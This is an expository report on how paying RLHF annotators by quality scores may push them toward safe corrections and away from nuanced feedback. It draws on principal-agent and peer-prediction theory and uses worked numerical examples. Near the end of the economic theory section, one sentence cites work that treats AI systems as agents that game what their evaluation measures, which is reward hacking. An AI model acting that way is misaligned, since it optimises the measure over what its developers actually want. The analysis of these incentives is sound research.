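# Paying annotators by score: whether safe corrections displace nuanced feedback

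## What annotators are asked for, and how they are scored and paid

Companies that develop AI language models pay people to judge, criticise and correct what the models write, and then train the models on the results. This report calls these people annotators, though their job titles also include AI trainer, rater and labeller. Some do simple labelling, while others are programmers, lawyers or bankers whom developers reach through brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that rates for these professionals can reach $150 an hour or more. Developers cannot easily see how carefully an annotator has worked, so many pay schemes score the feedback and make a bonus, a rate of pay or continued access to work depend on the score. This report calls any such scheme score-based pay.

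Annotators paid by score may learn to play safe. Suppose a model answers a question about a medicine and gives the wrong year for its approval. It also gives dosing advice that is correct for most patients but misleading for some, such as those with weak kidneys. Correcting the year is a safe correction, because anyone can look it up and almost any checker will accept the fix. Correcting the dosing advice takes medical knowledge, and a checker without that knowledge may mark the correction as wrong or as a quibble. This is a nuanced correction, meaning one that takes effort or expertise, that checkers may dispute, and that may be worth more to the developer. Displacement is a fall in the share of nuanced corrections caused by a scoring rule.

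### From a judgement to a trained model

The best-known method for training on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, it collects human preferences and uses them to train another model, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly.

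Most of the human input consists of comparisons, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better and by how much. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, annotators could choose one of six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or reject both. They were also asked for a reason in one or two sentences. In a rating, the annotator scores a single answer, for instance from 1 to 5. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information.

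The usual reward model rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden score *r* and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The probability that an annotator chooses one response over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If one response scores higher by 1, it has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it scores higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

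The formula uses very little information from each annotator. Even where the form offers eight grades of preference, developers have often reduced the answer to a binary choice before training. Suppose an annotator compares two versions of the medicine answer, one with the year fixed and one with the warning about kidneys added, and picks the one with the warning. The reward model receives only that choice, without the reason for it. It has to infer the reason from many such choices, and if annotators mostly choose the correct year in such pairs, it will learn to reward correct years.

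Written critiques and edits preserve the reason for an annotator's judgment. For the *HelpSteer3* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to write two to ten sentences on how helpful an answer was. Separate pools of people then edited the answer to match the comments. More than 7,000 annotators took part. NVIDIA used the results to train one model that writes critiques and another that edits answers, so this kind of feedback can shape a model without passing through a reward model.

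A nuanced remark can still be discarded after the annotator has written it, for reasons unrelated to pay. Three to five people commented on each answer in *HelpSteer3*, and the team kept only the three whose overall verdicts agreed most. If one pharmacist calls the medicine answer slightly helpful while four other annotators call it perfectly helpful, the pharmacist's comment is dropped. Wang and colleagues adopted the rule because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. The rule ignores what the comments say, so a pharmacist who objects to the dose but gives the same verdict as the others is kept. For the editing data, a language model also compared each comment with the editor's summary of changes, and the team dropped comments that the editor seemed not to have acted on. A low count of nuanced corrections in a finished dataset therefore does not show that annotators held anything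 back, since the filters may have removed some.

### Four ways to score an annotator

Little is publicly known about how developers collect this data. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process and knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all their human preference data together with the collection methods. The rest of this section is based on platforms' help pages, a few research projects and one broker's guide for applicants.

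A **golden question** is a test item with a known answer, which the company mixes into ordinary work. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers*, a help page that the crowd-work platform last updated in March 2023, tells customers to make at least 1% of all tasks golden questions and to give each worker a skill level based on the share they answer correctly. Mercor's *What is an AI Trainer?*, a guide for 2026, lists agreement with "gold standards" among the things platforms track.

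Good golden questions exclude disputed cases by design. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the answers should be close to certain, because a question that splits careful people evenly cannot distinguish a thoughtful annotator from one who guesses. Their method picks the comparisons about which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model matched the human choice more than 90% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. The wrong year would make a good golden question but the advice on the dose would not, so an annotator's golden-question score is almost no evidence of whether they catch problems like the dose advice. The scoring doesn't penalize catching them either, provided the annotator cannot tell which items are tests.

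**Agreement with peers.** Several people do the same task, and the platform treats the majority's answer as correct. Toloka's *Majority vote*, from July 2023, includes an example rule that bans a worker from a project when fewer than 65% of their responses match the majority. The same page describes a case where this method fails. Workers must choose at least three of twenty categories for a picture, or report that the picture did not load. Few workers will choose exactly the same categories, so the tasks that enter the calculation will mostly be those where everyone reported a missing picture. The skill score would then rest on agreement about a feature that everyone can see without effort, and Toloka concludes that it would be unreliable.

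Toloka also advises against majority voting for questions of taste, such as which of two images a worker prefers, and for tasks where workers could not plausibly give identical answers. That advice would rule out majority voting for most written critiques and many of the comparisons used in RLHF. Recent RLHF datasets such as *HelpSteer3* are filtered by agreement, but discarding a comment is different from cutting its writer's pay. The documents that tie peer agreement to a worker's standing are Toloka's older ones.

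**A reviewer's grade.** Somebody has to read open-ended work to grade it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from largely the same group, describes expert checking as the industry's main current method of quality control. Mercor describes a reviewer who compares a newcomer's first tasks with the project standard. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the predecessor of *HelpSteer3*, the vendor put every annotation through at least two human reviews, after which agreement between annotators on helpfulness reached 0.706 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement could rise because reviewers caught mistakes or because they removed honest differences of opinion, and kappa doesn't distinguish between the two.

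Annotators may also be judged against the developer's own preferences. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in 2022, it screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%, and graded their sample answers to sensitive prompts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, in which case an annotator's disagreement with them would count as poor work.

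*How Humans Help LLMs* models an annotator who either judges carefully or flips a coin, and whose score is the rate of agreement with an expert. In this model, judging carefully can lower an annotator's score on some items. Suppose that 80% of careful annotators would choose the medicine answer with the kidney warning, but only 30% of the experts who check the work would. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), while one who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues think it unlikely that annotators and experts would disagree on most items, which seems right, so careful annotators should still score higher overall. But an annotator who can guess which items they and the expert will disagree on has a reason to choose the expert's likely answer on those items.

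Reviewers can also read only a fraction of the work. Liu and colleagues analysed four preference datasets. On three of them, even an ideal checker would need 100 to 500 items to judge one annotator's diligence with reasonable confidence, because many of the comparisons are close calls. They point out that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could have them do the annotating instead.

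**Effect on the trained model.** In principle, the developer could pay annotators by how much their feedback improves the model. This would measure what the developer wants, and it would reward the kidney warning if the warning mattered. But one person's effect on the model is almost impossible to measure, because developers pool each annotator's data with that of many others and with AI-generated data, and the result shows up late, across dozens of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues rule out grading individuals this way in both papers for these reasons. Neither Toloka's help pages nor Mercor's guide lists this measure among the checks, and the scores in documented use are all proxies for it.

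### What the score controls

The simplest arrangement is a bonus on top of base pay for work that passes. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), which measures how AI agents handle long office tasks, gives a rather severe example. Annotators did the tasks themselves so that the researchers could time them. Anyone whose first submission failed the quality check scored zero for the task, even if a revised version later passed. If two annotators both passed the first time, the faster could score 2 and the slower 1. The top quarter of annotators by score received 1.5 times the base daily salary. They were producing office documents, not feedback for RLHF, so the example shows that such bonuses exist in AI data work but is little evidence of how common they are in model training.

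Pay rates can also depend on scores. Toloka's older documentation describes "dynamic pricing", in which customers pay more to workers with higher skill scores. Neevo, another crowd-work platform, pays only for the part done correctly when work partly fails its quality standard.

Access to work is the best documented of the three, and probably matters most to people who live on this income. Mercor tells applicants that high performers typically get more complex task queues, that low consistency can restrict access, and that steady income often depends on reputation. CloudResearch's Connect platform, which matches people with research projects and is not specific to AI, keeps participants in either "good" or "restricted" standing, and restricted participants see few or no projects. In an example rule from Toloka, a worker loses access to a project when fewer than 75% of their answers to control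 tasks are correct. With an acceptance threshold like this, a single disputed correction may lose someone just above the line their job, while someone well above it can have a few disputed and keep working. This suggests that any displacement should be strongest among annotators near the line.

### The claim, link by link

The worry is based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people are rewarded for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart put forward the original version in 1975, about statistical relationships that break down when a central bank tries to use them to guide policy. The share of an annotator's corrections that reviewers accept is a reasonable sign of good work when pay doesn't depend on it, since careless annotators have more corrections rejected. Once pay depends on it, an annotator can raise that share by being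 more accurate or by submitting only the corrections that reviewers never reject. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect some of this safe selection, but evidence is needed to show how much occurs.

The full claim about annotation needs three things to be true:

1. The score changes which feedback annotators give.
2. The feedback that goes missing was valuable.
3. The model trained without it is worse.

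Evidence for one link does not establish the others. An experiment might show that annotators under an acceptance threshold stop mentioning the kidneys. That would support the link from score to behaviour, but it would not show that anyone needed the remark. Effort also makes the link from score to behaviour harder to test. Wang and colleagues found that editors who ignored the feedback they had been given tended to shorten the answers, by 122 characters on average, and attributed this partly to deleting being easier than writing. People take the easier option for their own reasons, so a test of the claim has to show that the score makes them do it more.

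Nuanced feedback may not be worth more than safe corrections. A wrong year in an answer about a medicine is a real error, and fixing a thousand of them may do more good than one subtle point about dosage. A disputed correction may also simply be wrong, because the annotator misremembered the kidney advice or was thinking of a different medicine. Some disagreement doesn't reflect a considered view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often give answers without holding any real opinion, and reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A scoring rule that discourages disputed corrections will therefore remove some bad corrections along with the pharmacist's warning, and the developer loses only if such warnings would have helped more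 than the bad corrections would have hurt.

Losing good feedback may not affect the model. Another annotator may give the same warning, or the model may have already learned it from medical texts. The damage should be greatest where few annotators have the relevant knowledge and the developer has no other source for it.

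## Economic theory of pay tied to a partial measure

Economists usually study pay of this kind with a principal-agent model, in which a principal (here, the developer) must set pay for an agent (the annotator) without seeing everything the agent does. The standard version gives the agent a single task, so pay can only affect how hard the agent works. The concern that safe corrections displace nuanced feedback is about which work the annotator chooses, so studying it requires a model with at least two tasks.

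*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model of pay tied to a partial measure of the work. Its main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in order to teach the basic skills that standardised tests cover. The model gives conditions under which the opponents are right.

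### Two tasks, one of them measured

Call the agent's effort on the measured task $t_1$ and on the unmeasured task $t_2$. For an annotator, $t_1$ is work on safe corrections and $t_2$ is work on nuanced ones. (Checkers do accept some nuanced corrections, so treating them as entirely unmeasured is a simplification.) The principal sees only $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and pays a fixed sum $\beta$ plus a rate $\alpha$ for each unit of $x$. To the agent, the deal is worth

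$$\alpha t_1 + \beta - C(t_1,t_2) - \tfrac{1}{2} r\alpha^2\sigma^2$$

where $C$ is the personal cost of the effort and $r$ measures how much the agent dislikes risk. The agent adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it pays:

$$C_1 = \alpha, \qquad C_2 = 0$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. Under the second condition, the agent can still put effort into the unmeasured task, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point. A teacher on a fixed salary, for example, still teaches some higher-order thinking and stops when more of it would become a burden.

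Now suppose the principal raises $\alpha$. Effort on the measured task goes up. The effect on the other task depends on $C_{12}$, which is how much extra work on one task raises the cost of a little more work on the other. For $C_2$ to stay at zero, the two efforts must move together according to

$$\frac{dt_2}{d\alpha} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}\,\frac{dt_1}{d\alpha}$$

$C_{22}$ is positive because each task gets more tiring the more of it a person does. If both tasks draw on the same hours, $C_{12}$ is also positive, and each extra unit of measured effort reduces unmeasured effort by $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units.

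The principal has to weigh that loss against the gain. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be what a little more of each effort is worth to the principal. Raising $\alpha$ brings in $B_1$ for every extra unit of measured effort, loses $B_2C_{12}/C_{22}$ through the effort it drives out, and exposes the agent to more risk, for which the principal must compensate. The best rate balances these:

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

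Some made-up numbers, ignoring risk, illustrate the top line. Suppose a unit of measured effort is worth 1 and drives out half a unit of unmeasured effort. If unmeasured effort is also worth 1 per unit, the best rate is 0.5, half what the principal would pay if there were only one task. If unmeasured effort is worth 2, the best rate is zero. Above 2 the formula gives a negative rate, which would be useless in practice because an annotator could collect the money by submitting rubbish. The principal then does best to pay nothing for the measured task, even if the measure is perfectly accurate, so checking dates more accurately would not help a developer in this position.

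Under the formula, score-based pay can also be beneficial. If the tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and a higher rate for the measured task increases effort on both. An annotator who reads the medicine answer closely enough to catch the wrong year may also notice the dosing advice. But if the annotator finds wrong years by searching for numbers and looking them up, this leaves less time for the dosing advice. Both cases seem plausible, and the theory does not establish which is more common.

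Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case in which an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other, using the example of a contractor remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. Under a fixed price, the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work, doesn't mind how it is divided, and so follows the owner's wishes. The best linear contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Real annotators would presumably shift only part of their effort in response to a small bonus, since few people find two kinds of work exactly interchangeable.

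Under fixed pay, an agent gives only as much effort as they are willing to give without a further reward, and an annotator who finds the work dull may give very little. Paying by accepted corrections instead of by the hour may get a developer more work, but of the wrong kind.

Instead of weakening the incentive, the principal can separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A developer could pay one group by the piece to check dates and pay pharmacists by the hour to check doses, so that no annotator would choose between the two kinds of correction.

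A related model by the economist George Baker, which Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, may fit annotation more closely. In it, the agent can see what each situation calls for and the principal cannot, so the agent puts effort into the wrong situations. Annotators are often in this position, since they know which answers contain a subtle problem and the developer does not. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies both results to AI systems, treating the AI system as the agent, which works towards what its evaluation measures.

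### Paying for agreement with a superior

In the multitask model, nuanced work disappears because it takes effort away from work that pays. But a pharmacist who has already noticed the dosing problem might still leave it out. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) gives a reason, which is that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm judges them by it.

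*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model plainly. A boss needs to estimate some number $X$, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can study the question and produce an estimate $S$, which is more accurate the harder the employee works. The boss has a rougher estimate $B$, and nobody will ever learn anything more about $X$. The boss cannot pay for accuracy directly, so the boss pays according to how close $S$ is to $B$. This encourages effort because both are estimates of $X$, so an employee who gets closer to $X$ will on average get closer to $B$. The scheme has a problem when the employee can learn about $B$ without studying the question.

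Suppose a pharmacist grades the medicine answer from 1 to 5 and loses pay in proportion to the square of the distance from a reviewer's grade. The pharmacist thinks the answer deserves a 2. The reviewer is equally likely to spot the dosing problem and give the answer a 2, or to miss the problem and give it a 4. If the pharmacist reports a 2, the average penalty is 2 (nothing half the time and 4 the other half). If the pharmacist reports a 3, the penalty is 1 either way. The pharmacist therefore does best to report a 3, a grade neither of them believes is right. If the pharmacist knows that this reviewer never checks doses, the best report is a 4, and the developer learns nothing it couldn't have learned from the reviewer.

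In Prendergast's model, the pressure to conform comes from the firm's need to get effort out of the worker, so it doesn't require a vain boss or a timid worker. This pressure causes losses even if workers are indifferent to risk. A firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether so that its workers have no reason to be dishonest. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the same advice for a different reason.

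Overcoming Bias points out that a boss in Prendergast's model should discourage yes-men by hiding any opinion until the last possible moment, whereas real bosses with yes-men tend to make their views known. The post suggests that their own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. An annotation platform can easily hide a reviewer's verdict until the annotator has submitted the work. Hiding the reviewer's habits is harder, because annotators learn them from the guidelines and from their own rejected corrections. A pharmacist can also guess, without inside information, that a reviewer with no medical training will know little about kidneys.

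Competition between workers can have a similar effect. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins find that employees competing for promotion agree too much with their supervisor when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives later. The second condition often holds in annotation, because the developer may never find out whether a disputed correction was right.

Economists disagree about whether the conflict between effort and honesty is unavoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that under an optimally designed contract the worker both exerts effort and reports truthfully, so the firm loses nothing. Prendergast's conclusion therefore depends on which contracts the firm can use. A platform that pays a bonus for matching the reviewer is using a much cruder contract and still faces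 the conflict.

These results all concern idealised workers. *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (Prendergast, 1999), a survey of the field, found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less evidence that firms design contracts as the theory predicts. The theory is therefore a better guide to how annotators might respond to a score than to whether developers have already allowed for that response.

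### Hourly earnings in an invented example

An example with invented figures can show how large the incentive might be. An annotator can make either safe or nuanced corrections, and earns $1 for each correction that a checker accepts and nothing for the rest. A nuanced correction is worth ten times as much to the developer as a safe one, whether or not the checker accepts it.

| | Safe corrections | Nuanced corrections |
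|---|---|---|
| Minutes for each | 3 | 12 |
| Corrections per hour | 20 | 5 |
| Share that checkers accept | 95% | 60% |
| Annotator's earnings per hour | $19 | $3 |
| Value to the developer per hour | 20 units | 50 units |

The annotator earns more than six times as much from safe corrections, but the nuanced ones are worth two and a half times as much to the developer. To make the annotator indifferent between the two, the developer would have to pay about $6.33 (19 divided by 3) for each accepted nuanced correction.

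That ratio of 6.3 is the product of two factors. Nuanced corrections take four times as long, which is the kind of difference in effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom study. Checkers also accept only 60% of them, compared with 95% of safe corrections, which multiplies the gap by another 1.6 and is closer to Prendergast's problem. Better checkers would remove only the smaller factor. If they accepted 95% of nuanced corrections too, the annotator would still earn only $4.75 an hour from them.

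At the higher price, the developer would get 50 units of value for $19 instead of 20 units. But the developer has to be able to tell the two kinds of correction apart. An annotator who could pass off three-minute corrections as nuanced ones would make about $120 an hour.

The developer's loss depends heavily on the assumption that a nuanced correction is worth ten times as much as a safe one. Annotators make four safe corrections in the time one nuanced correction takes. If a nuanced correction were worth only three times as much, an hour of safe corrections would be worth more (20 units against 15), and the developer would prefer them, as the annotator does. If the developer discards the corrections that checkers reject, the break-even ratio rises from 4 to about 6.3. At a ratio of ten, an hour of nuanced corrections would still be worth more, but only by 30 units to 19.

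### Adding an acceptance threshold

Suppose the annotator also submits corrections in batches of ten and needs at least eight acceptances. If each verdict is independent, the chance of passing is the sum

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a checker accepts each one. For safe corrections $p$ is 0.95 and the annotator passes about 99% of the time. For nuanced corrections $p$ is 0.6 and the figure is about 17%.

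An annotator can also mix the two kinds, and most probably would. The same invented figures give the following results for mixed batches.

| Nuanced corrections in a batch of ten | Value to the developer per hour | Chance of passing one batch | Chance of passing ten batches in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 units | 99% | 89% |
| 1 | 29 units | 97% | 71% |
| 2 | 35 units | 92% | 42% |
| 5 | 44 units | 60% | under 1% |
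| 10 | 50 units | 17% | under 1% |

The same score threshold can have a mild or a severe effect, depending on what the annotator loses by missing it. If a failed batch costs only that batch's bonus, the annotator can include one or two nuanced corrections without much risk, and the developer gets much of the benefit of nuanced feedback. If a single failure ends the annotator's access to the project, even one nuanced correction per batch is dangerous over ten batches.

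The number of corrections used for each pass-or-fail decision also matters. If the platform required 80 acceptances out of 100 instead of 8 out of 10, an annotator could make a fifth of the corrections nuanced and still pass more than 99% of the time, because chance would affect the acceptance rate less. An annotator who made only nuanced corrections would almost never pass.

Thresholds and piece rates also affect different people. Suppose the pharmacist knows the kidney advice by heart and can write the correction in two minutes. At $1 per accepted correction, such corrections earn $18 an hour (30 an hour, of which checkers accept 60%), almost the same as safe ones. The piece rate then gives the pharmacist hardly any reason to avoid them. The threshold still does, because meeting it depends only on the chance of acceptance, not on how long a correction takes. If this is right, piece rates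 should mainly discourage nuanced corrections that need research, while thresholds should also discourage those that an expert could make at once.

### A contract model for preference annotators

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues apply principal-agent theory directly to RLHF annotators. The annotator again either judges a comparison carefully or flips a coin, and chooses the share of comparisons to judge carefully, $\eta$, between 0 and 1. A higher $\eta$ takes more effort and gives the developer better data, but the developer cannot observe $\eta$.

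Because careful people can disagree about which answer is better, Liu and colleagues propose checking annotators against themselves. The platform shows the annotator some comparisons twice and counts how often the two choices match. Random choices match half the time. Careful choices match with probability $1-\delta/2$, where $\delta$ is small and allows for honest wavering. Overall, the chance of a match is

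$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\eta}{2}$$

With $\delta$ at 0.02, the value in the simulations, an annotator who is always careful matches 99% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons matches about 89% of the time.

This rule removes Prendergast's problem for comparisons. A pharmacist who prefers the medicine answer with the kidney warning both times gets full marks, whatever a reviewer would have chosen. But so does someone who always picks the longer answer, or the one with the correct year. In the model, careless annotators choose at random, which leaves out those who follow a quick rule. Annotators who know about the repeated items would have good reason to adopt one.

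Liu and colleagues then compare two ways of turning the check into pay. Under a bonus contract, the annotator gets a base salary plus a fixed bonus for passing enough of the checks. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. The benchmark for both is what the developer could achieve if it could see $\eta$ directly. With $n$ checked items, the developer's shortfall from this benchmark shrinks in proportion to

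$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}} \;\text{ for bonus contracts}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\;\text{ for linear contracts}$$

Increasing the number of checked items from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its original size under a linear contract, but only to about 44% under a bonus contract. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can improve on the $1/n$ rate, although a more complicated one could be better by a constant factor.

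The bonus contract does worse because one more careful judgement matters a great deal to an annotator near the threshold but hardly at all to one far from it. Annotators therefore aim somewhat above the threshold, but bad luck can still cost them the whole bonus, and risk-averse annotators want higher pay for bearing that risk. Under a linear contract, one unlucky item reduces pay only slightly. The linear contract's advantage depends on annotators being able to vary their care by small amounts. Earlier work found that bonus contracts do best when the agent can choose only from a fixed list of effort levels, but Liu and colleagues argue that such a list is unnatural for annotation.

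More informative checks reduce the shortfall under either contract. Self-consistency checks have the greatest advantage over expert checks when comparisons are close, because experts and careful annotators then often disagree by chance. Liu and colleagues use the same principal-agent set-up in their paper on golden questions.

The model cannot represent displacement because effort in it is a single quantity. The annotator takes equal care with every comparison and can only raise or lower the overall level, so they cannot put more care into dates and less into doses. The model is about carelessness, and Liu and colleagues present it as a benchmark for choices between pairs of answers, not for all annotation work.

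Whether the work involves one kind of effort or two matters most when the annotator is indifferent to risk. In Liu and colleagues' model, which has one kind, a linear contract with a high enough rate then gets the developer as much as watching the annotator directly would, regardless of the number of checks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's home contractor example, which has two, the worker is also indifferent to risk, but any positive rate ruins the job, making the same pay rule the worst choice. Before treating the convergence rates as a case for linear pay, a developer would need to know whether its annotators can choose what to work on.

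### What the displacement argument needs

The argument applies only if annotators have some choice over what they report. Written critiques give them a lot, since the pharmacist can mention the year, the dose, both or neither. A comparison gives them less, though they can still decide how closely to read and how much weight to give the kidney warning. If the developer asks a direct question, such as whether the dose is safe for someone with weak kidneys, the annotator can't avoid the subject but can still give the answer a reviewer expects.

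Nuanced corrections must also be less worthwhile for the annotator, because they take longer, checkers reject them more often, or both. Specialist reviewers could remove the difference in rejection rates. Hourly pay removes the penalty for taking longer, provided the platform does not also set a quota. An annotator with hourly pay and a specialist reviewer would have little reason to prefer safe corrections, but would still have a strong reason if the reviewer were a generalist and the threshold were strict.

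Finally, pay must not reflect the difference in value. In the invented example, if the developer paid $10 for each accepted nuanced correction, in line with its value, the annotator would earn $30 an hour from nuanced corrections and $19 from safe ones. To pay this way, the developer would need a checker who can recognise a valuable correction, and such a checker would probably have accepted more than 60% of the nuanced ones in the first place.

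The incentive to report a problem also depends on how the score is calculated. If the platform counts accepted corrections and ignores rejected ones, the pharmacist who has already noticed the dosing problem loses only the two minutes spent writing it down if the correction is rejected. If the platform scores the share of corrections accepted, a rejection also lowers the score, so saying nothing may be the better choice.

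Even when all these conditions hold, annotators may not behave as the theory predicts. Some will take pride in catching the dosing problem and accept the lower pay. Others will not know their acceptance rates well enough to work out which corrections pay best. The models give the direction of the incentive and, with real figures for time and acceptance, could give its size. Experiments are needed to measure how far annotators follow it.

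## Game theory of scoring annotators by agreement

When a platform scores annotators against one another, each person's best report depends on what the others are likely to report. Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. They call these payment rules peer prediction, because the rules compare each report with other people's reports and need no known answer. Most of the research is about getting careless people to make an effort. It matters for nuanced corrections because a rule that pays for agreement can give similar scores to a careless report and to one that few people could have made.

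### Output agreement

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays an annotator a fixed amount for matching a randomly chosen peer and nothing otherwise. The ESP game used this rule to award points to players who labelled images. Suppose a platform asks annotators whether the medicine answer contains a medical error, and only 20% of them know enough to notice the dosing problem. At $1 a match, a pharmacist who reports the problem earns 20 cents on average, while one who answers no earns 80 cents. Both have already found the problem, so the 60-cent difference isn't due to effort.

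According to Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) in *Peer Truth Serum*, output agreement rewards honesty when each annotator believes that a peer's most likely observation is the same as their own. That belief is reasonable for two people counting the customers in the same restaurant at the same time, but not for a customer who is unhappy with a highly rated product and may well think that most other buyers are satisfied. Safe corrections usually meet this condition, but subtle ones usually don't, because they address problems that most peers would miss.

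A majority-vote rule with a threshold is more lenient. Suppose a quarter of all items contain an error that only 20% of annotators notice, and the pharmacist reports every one but otherwise agrees with the majority. The pharmacist then matches the majority on 75% of items, which is above the 65% limit in Toloka's example rule, and stays on the project. If 40% of items contained such errors, the pharmacist would match the majority on only 60% and lose access.

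### Paying more for rare reports

Faltings and colleagues' own rule, the Peer Truth Serum, still pays only for matches but divides the reward by how common the report is. In its simplest form, an annotator who gives report $r$ receives

$$\frac{1}{R(r)} \text{ for a match}, \qquad 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $R(r)$ is the share of all reports so far that gave the same answer. If annotators report errors on 5% of items overall, a match on "error" pays $20 and a match on "no error" pays about $1.05. The pharmacist now expects 0.20/0.05 = $4 from reporting the dosing problem and 0.80/0.95 = $0.84 from saying nothing.

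The correction helps because it pays the pharmacist for what they learned by reading the answer. Before reading it, the pharmacist would have put the chance of a peer reporting an error at 5%. Finding the problem raises that chance to 20%, which is still low but four times as high as before, while the chance of a peer reporting "no error" falls only from 95% to 80%. The rule also doesn't encourage annotators to invent errors. An annotator who hasn't read the answer expects $1 from either report (0.05/0.05 or 0.95/0.95), and one who knows the answer is sound expects less than $1 from reporting an error.

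For honesty to pay, Faltings and colleagues require that an annotator's observation raise the probability of the matching report by a larger factor than that of any other report. This condition can fail for the hardest problems. The 5% figure covers every kind of error, including wrong years. Suppose the pharmacist finds a drug interaction that only 3% of peers would notice. Reporting it is worth $0.60 (0.03/0.05), and silence is worth $1.02 (0.97/0.95). The platform could fix this by counting dosing and interaction errors separately. If annotators reported such errors on only 0.5% of items, reporting the interaction would be worth $6. But the platform would have to define the categories in advance, and for written critiques someone would have to decide whether two comments describe the same error.

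The theory also assumes that annotators start with the same beliefs, that the published frequencies are close to those beliefs, and that nobody colludes. It assumes each annotator takes part only once, whereas real annotators may work on a project for months and learn what their peers tend to say. Pay also becomes erratic, since the pharmacist's $4 is an average from a one-in-five chance of $20. Everyone always answering "no error" is still an equilibrium, because an annotator who reports an error alone has no peer to match and so gains nothing.

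### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) removes the reward for giving every item the same answer. In the simplest version of its rule, an annotator earns 1 for matching a peer on an item they have both judged, and loses 1 if their report on a second item matches the peer's report on a third. Those last two reports concern different items, so a match between them doesn't show agreement about either one. If everyone always answers "no error", both comparisons match and each annotator earns 1 − 1 = 0. Answering by coin toss also earns 0 on average.

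Careful work earns more because two people who have read the same answer agree more often than two people who have read different ones. If each annotator judges an item correctly with probability $p$, and items are of two types with frequencies $P(H)$ and $P(L)$, the expected payment per item is

$$2(2p-1)^2\,P(H)\,P(L)$$

This is zero for an annotator who guesses ($p = 0.5$) and rises with accuracy. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. They assume that there are only two possible answers, that items look alike in advance, and that annotators don't know who else is judging the same item.

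For the pharmacist, a report's expected value is the chance of a match minus the rate at which peers give that report anyway. The table below compares the three rules, with errors still reported on 5% of items overall.

| Rule | 20% of peers notice: report it | 20% notice: say nothing | 3% notice: report it | 3% notice: say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
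| Reward divided by frequency | 4.00 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Chance agreement subtracted | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Under both corrected rules, reporting an error raises an annotator's expected score as long as peers are more likely to report one on this item than on an average item. Under output agreement, more than half of the peers would have to notice it. The corrections therefore protect many nuanced reports, but not those that almost nobody else could make, which may be the ones a developer hires a pharmacist to write.

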